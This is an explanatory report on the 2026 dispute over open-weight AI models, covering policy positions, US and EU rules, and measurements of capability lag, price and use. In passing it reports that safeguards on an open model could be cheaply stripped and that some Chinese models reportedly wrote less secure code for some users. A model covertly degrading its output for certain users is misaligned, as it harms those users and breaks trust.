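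The signatories argued that open models let an organisation use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. They expected competition among model developers, hosts and application makers to lower costs. They also argued that customers would keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

On safety, they conceded that developers lose control of weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable strength. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

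The letter's signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted targeted legal action against unlawful extraction from closed models. Signing did not commit anyone to publish a model, so it was easy for Google and OpenAI to support the letter.

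### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Open weights have little to do with this danger, he argued, because the worst case may be a model that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models potentially riskier here, but saw no point in stopping American businesses from using them, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.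 He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

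Amodei and the signatories therefore agreed that the government should not ban open models, but a mandatory test could still prevent some open releases. If a model were dangerous without its safeguards, its developer might be allowed to sell access to it but not to publish the weights. Amodei was right that such a test would not ban open models as a category, though it could become a ban on the strongest ones. He also acknowledged that testing would work only if it were global and China took part, because an American law would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model at home.

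OpenAI took a position between the two. It had signed the letter and said that advances in Chinese models were "not an argument against openness", but it also warned officials about distillation and wanted open models to fit within a national framework. It did not explain what that framework would require of anyone who wanted to publish weights.

### What would settle the safety arguments

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disputed their claims about safeguards and defence.

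| Question | The signatories | Amodei | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does publishing weights lead to better safeguards? | Yes, because many people can test and improve the model | Not necessarily, and users can remove them | How much it costs to strip the best safeguards from successive open models |
| Does wide access help defenders against hacking? | Yes, they need models as strong as the attackers' | Attackers may gain more | Successful attacks and repaired flaws before and after a strong open release |
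| Does it help defenders against biological attacks? | They did not discuss biology | Probably not, because defence takes years | Controlled trials of how much a model helps novices, and the time needed to produce vaccines |

The evidence on safeguards favours Amodei so far. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that anyone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Researchers have used open weights to develop better protections, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, but few developers of large models have shown that these protections work at scale.

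The effect on hacking is harder to judge because each side of the dispute has a good example. Hugging Face's staff needed an open model to analyse the July attack, while the attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Neither case shows whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, which depends largely on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose attackers and defenders use the same open model and find the same flaw on the same day. The attackers need three days to build an exploit, the software's maker needs ten days to release a fix, and half its customers take another month to install it. All the customers are exposed for a week, and half of them for more than five weeks, even though the defenders had the same model as the attackers.

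Researchers could try to measure whether open access mainly helps defenders by studying the effects of Z.ai's model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. If open access mainly helps defenders, companies that used such models should have repaired more flaws and suffered fewer serious attacks than similar companies that did not. A rise in attacks on everyone would instead support Amodei's position.

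Amodei's case is strongest on biology. He worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in a well-funded emergency. Giving everyone the same model does little to speed up vaccine production and distribution. He did not claim that current open models could provide this kind of help, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggested that it could not.

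He wanted tests before release to answer these questions, but they can answer only some. A laboratory can measure how much a retrained model helps a novice, but not easily how many hospitals will install a software fix. Officials would therefore also need to track what happened after each release.

### What each side stood to gain

Open models bring Nvidia more chip buyers and Microsoft and Amazon more cloud customers. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in start-ups that would rather build on free models than pay OpenAI. The signatories did not mention chip exports to China, which Amodei considered most important and which could bring Nvidia a lot of revenue.

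Anthropic earns its money from closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Free models of similar quality would reduce what it could charge. All three of Amodei's proposals would help his company. Chip controls and action on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and a large company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small one. David Sacks, a White House adviser who supports open models, warned that scrutiny of them could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. But Amodei opposed the ban on Chinese models, even though it would have helped Anthropic more directly than any of his three proposals.

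OpenAI and Google had mixed interests. Both sell closed models and publish smaller open ones, and Google also rents out computers that customers use to run other companies' models. Nvidia would gain from open models, and Anthropic from tests, whether or not they were right that these would help defenders or prevent an attack. These interests help explain why each company spoke up, but they do not make its arguments wrong.

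### The August framework

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for the voluntary testing that Trump had ordered in June. According to Axios, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review a company must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

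The exemption covers open models made by American companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for review anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies controlling AI than of Chinese competition.

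The exemption probably made little difference at first. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that even Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models, might not have to submit their closed models, so the weaker open models of the time were unlikely to qualify for review. The exemption will matter when an American company wants to publish a model as capable as the best closed ones. Testing before release is most useful in that case, because the developer cannot take the weights back if officials find a problem later. Exempting weak models therefore makes more sense than exempting open ones.

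Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American press reports, says exempt models might face review if their abilities improved suddenly. The White House did not publish the framework, which makes any change hard to follow. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, accepted that the government might need to keep its tests secret but saw no good reason to hide how the programme worked.

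### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act also treats open models more leniently, but the leniency ends once a model becomes powerful enough.

| | EU AI Act | American framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Voluntary |
| Which open models qualify | Those with a free, open-source licence and public weights, architecture and usage information | American open models |
| What they avoid | Most technical paperwork for regulators and customers | Government testing before release |
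| What they must still do | Respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data | Nothing |
| The most capable open models | No exemption; developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | Exempt |

The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can contest this. The largest Chinese training run that Epoch AI had identified by October 2026 used about twice that many. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably also fail the licence condition, because large companies that sell access to them need a separate agreement. The European approach is more consistent with the safety argument, since the rules get stricter as a model becomes more dangerous. But the number of operations is a crude measure of danger, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

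### What followed by December

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, proposed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to find out what prevents people from using American open models and help companies and start-ups overcome those barriers. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from hostile countries, comparing their cost, use and abilities with those of American open models and examining them for censorship, poor security and help with weapons. The bill would not restrict anyone's use of a model. A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026), but it had apparently gone no further by early December. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have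 to reintroduce it.

Others wanted the government to do more to get American models published. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argued that the United States should make safer open models a national priority. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed giving the leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want, so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats, if they publish capable open models on a regular schedule after independent risk tests. This would give closed developers a reason to publish, but the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to release, and the institute admitted that the range of models meeting both conditions might be narrow.

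Meanwhile, the government took small steps against Chinese models. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made the distillation accusations official. In October the Department of Homeland Security made public an order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. By November, officials were considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, one likely target, said it ran a limited number of Chinese models, and only through American providers. The government had itself used an Alibaba model on a website to help people search proposed regulations.

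The Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China went further on 20 November. They recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They compared the models with Huawei telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later had to pay $5 billion to replace. They also called for a national programme to build American open models with public computing power and "lawful access" to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

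The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. A company with a copy of Qwen can keep running it without Alibaba's help, while a telecoms network needs the maker's updates and spare parts. But running a model on American servers does not remove biases or weaknesses from its weights. The Manhattan Institute reports that independent testers found that several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. The chairmen also pointed out that buyers may not know that a product contains a renamed and adapted Chinese model.

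The White House still backed open weights. On 24 November an official told Reuters of its "strong support" for them, and open models remained outside the voluntary tests, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Trump and Vice-President JD Vance had just pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive over a scandal. They did so partly because they saw him as a protector of American open models, according to people familiar with the matter.

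Meta and Nvidia, which publish model weights, signed a voluntary White House accord in September alongside Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop a company's own models from entering systems unexpectedly. Nothing announced at that day's meeting with administration officials would require companies to test models before publishing their weights.

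Congress may take up that question in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would base a developer's duties on what its system can do. It would require plans for severe risks, incident reports and outside reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

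## How far open models trail closed ones, and who uses them

The arguments in Washington depended partly on how close open-weight models are to closed ones. Most estimates since late 2025 put the best open model three to seven months behind. Open models now process most of the text on some developer services, but they account for a much smaller share of customer spending.

### Measuring the lag

An open-weight model's capability lag is the number of days from when a closed model first scored at least as well to when the open weights became public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag using an index whose scale stays the same over time, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

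Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

Raschka calculated that Llama 3.1 trailed the closed frontier by 71 days at release, DeepSeek's R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in December, by 175. A company that refused to use Chinese models would therefore have been about six months behind instead of three.

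### The main estimates

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points.

For its May estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from randomly resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test favors open models, and when Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

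Six months is a better summary of the gap in early 2026 than four. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points equals almost seven months, and the earlier estimate of 7 points equals six. On 28 May 2026, the last day in Epoch's analysis, the leading closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.35 and the leading open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.60. That difference of 7.75 points equals 6.6 months. The first closed model to pass Kimi K2.6's score was Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, 6.3 months earlier. The estimates from points and from dates therefore agree if statistical ties don't count as catching up.

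The gap narrowed after Kimi K3 came out. Mozilla reports that it was 5 points on 1 September, or a little over four months at the same rate.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

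AISI treated the network attack as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests, and a model could get stuck through poor planning as easily as through poor hacking. AISI probably also underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune its set-up for them. It warned against using the result to predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large gains in April. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3. The model beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

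Mozilla compared open and closed models using data from METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It found that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Mozilla estimates that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A 1.74-fold gap is about 0.8 of a doubling, so open models trail by about 4.4 months. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's method.

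The nine-month figure is a projection from a late November 2026 Tom's Hardware report, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It assumes that tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
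| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Projection for Chinese models | Up to 9 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results on narrower skills. Open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly (September 2026) and by six to seven months on hacking (October 2026).

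### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends most on the choice of test. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, was 71 days behind on the index that Raschka used. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and did so with the same Llama model.

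Developers can also train towards well-known benchmarks, which inflates their models' scores. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score, which would exaggerate the gap.

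Developers' own results can understate the lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, in Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known software flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch put the same model six to seven months behind across its hacking tests. Safeguards may explain part of the difference, because a public closed model that refuses a hacking task can score below its real ability.

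Most estimates also leave out models that closed developers have not released to the public. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. If the two were equally capable, counting restricted models would raise Ergo's lag at release from 175 days to 238.

Changes to an index can widen the measured gap between open and closed models even when the models stay the same. On 1 September, according to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Between those dates, Anthropic had released a better model, and Artificial Analysis had added tests, including one for false statements, on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

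Forecasts from these trends have a poor record. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through the gap on the Artificial Analysis index and got zero on that date. Dborin did not believe the forecast, and he found that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Mozilla's estimates could be used for a similar forecast. They show task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates lasted.

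### Price per token and per task

Open models are not always much cheaper than closed ones. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, compared prices in July, assuming customers send nine tokens for every one they receive. The median open model near the frontier cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, a closed model then seven months old, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost roughly 90% less. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists Z.ai's price for GLM-5.2 as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, which averages $1.70 per million at the same nine-to-one ratio.

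A price per token can mislead because some models use more tokens than others for the same job, as Kimi K3 did.

AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar skill | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

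DeepSeek raised its output prices in August, by a factor of up to 4.6 according to Mozilla. Even if the full increase applied to the whole cost, the task would have cost only about $1.30.

AISI's comparison leaves out tasks that one model sometimes failed. On those tasks, a cheap model loses part of its cost advantage. If GLM-5.2 solved a task only half the time at $6.12 an attempt, each success would cost $12.24 on average, plus the time spent checking the failures. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, though it ran the open models on other companies' servers.

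### Who uses open models

Download counts are the most quoted measure of use, but one of the worst. They leave out closed models, and automated requests inflate them, as happened with Llama. The 10 billion downloads claimed for Chinese models and the 350 million for Llama also cover different dates and possibly different websites, so they can't be used to calculate each country's share.

Traffic through gateways, which let a developer reach many models through one API, is a closer measure of actual use. Mozilla reported that eight of the ten models with the most tokens on the gateway OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Tunguz calculated that open models produced 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify.

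Vercel, which runs another gateway, also publishes spending data. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open models handled 29% of tokens on the gateway in June, up from 11% in April, but accounted for under 4% of spending. By September they had about 71% of tokens and 23% of spending, according to Banyan Hill's *AI's 80% Reversal*, an investment newsletter that used Vercel's data. Customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones in June, and about eight times as much in September.

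A few heavy users can account for much of the token count. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) says that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open model in production in June. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* show that in the three months to mid-November, five of the six models used by the most teams were Claude or GPT models. Many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and never appear in gateway data, so that data probably overstates open models' share of the whole market.

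Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers and found that half used both open and closed models, 29% only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Although Mozilla favours open models, the survey found that they reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Asked about difficulties, 27% of respondents named the cost of computers and 23% the complexity of running a model, while 17% said the models were not good enough. Closing the capability lag would therefore not remove the most common obstacles.

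Scientific papers give a longer record of model use. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched about 21 million articles for the names of language models and trained a classifier to separate papers whose researchers had used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin looked most closely at papers that used a single family of models, because their researchers had chosen a family rather than compared several. The classifier agreed with the labels in 89% of test cases, so the percentages are approximate.

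Open models appeared in 44.0% of these papers in the first half of 2026. GPT models' share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%, and the share for Alibaba's Qwen rose to 22.0%. Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in only 0.7%.

Most of the growth came from Chinese models, which researchers in China were much more likely to use. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open models, the shares were 15.0% and 18.5%. Dunivin concluded that this was not a general turn towards open science. Language, price and access probably mattered more, though researchers rarely explain in their papers why they chose a model.

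### How the bond market reacted

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines whether investors respond differently to open and closed releases. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had earlier found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around major AI releases, nearly all of them closed. Yields partly reflect investors' expectations of economic growth, so the fall surprised anyone who thought AI would speed up growth.

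Björkegren added more open models, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He tracked bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. Across all 47 releases, the effects roughly cancelled out. Corporate bond yields moved similarly.

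He suggests that investors may expect the gains from open models to spread more widely, or expect companies to borrow more to build their own computing systems. He found no meaningful difference by model quality, distance from the frontier or, among open releases, whether the developer was Chinese.

The result is fragile. The 47 windows of 31 days add up to 1,457 days in a period with about 700 trading days, so a typical day falls inside two of them. Björkegren separated the effects of overlapping releases with a regression that assumes they add together. He also had to assume that developers do not time releases around other events that move bonds. The difference between open and closed releases held up in most of his checks, but the rise around open releases alone was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend. His results for technology shares were too noisy to support a conclusion.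 The falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares around Kimi K3's release are more directly relevant to a developer choosing a strategy, though that evidence also has problems.

### What a lead of some months is worth

Suppose a closed developer spends $2 billion on a model that earns $500 million a month, after running costs, until a free open model matches it. The developer needs a four-month lead to recover the money. With a 64-day lead, which is what Fable 5.1 had over Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would recover about half.

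In September, customers of Vercel's gateway still spent 77% of their money there on closed models, although open ones were only some months behind and much cheaper. Some of that premium pays for abilities that general indexes do not show. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on an expert-graded test of professional work. On the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 89% of the facts hidden in a very long text, compared with 41% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Closed services also include privacy and security certifications, which a company running its own model has to arrange for itself. These advantages can outlast a lead on benchmarks, but developers need another training run to gain each new lead.

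For a developer that restricts a model on safety grounds, the lag is the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's range of four to seven months, counted from Mythos Preview's release in April 2026, runs from August to November. GLM-5.3, which an American developer judged about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, came out in August, at the start of that period. Epoch AI says its researchers used GLM-5.3 in October to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic's June estimate that rivals would need another 6 to 12 months was probably too long for exploit building.

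Open developers can earn more by being close to the frontier than by charging low prices. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* notes that low-priced open models had gained traffic for months without gaining much revenue. In July 2026 open models' share of spending more than doubled to 8.6%, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai accounted for over 90% of the growth. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, and that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

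Moonshot's own share of spending reached 2.3% that month, but it was K3's only supplier for part of the month. Once the weights are public, Moonshot has to compete with other hosts or collect licence fees from them, and a better open model may arrive within months. A developer six months behind has a harder task because closed companies also sell cheap models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which about one in nine teams on Vercel's gateway used in the autumn. Amazon and Nvidia can accept that position more easily than Moonshot because they earn their money elsewhere.
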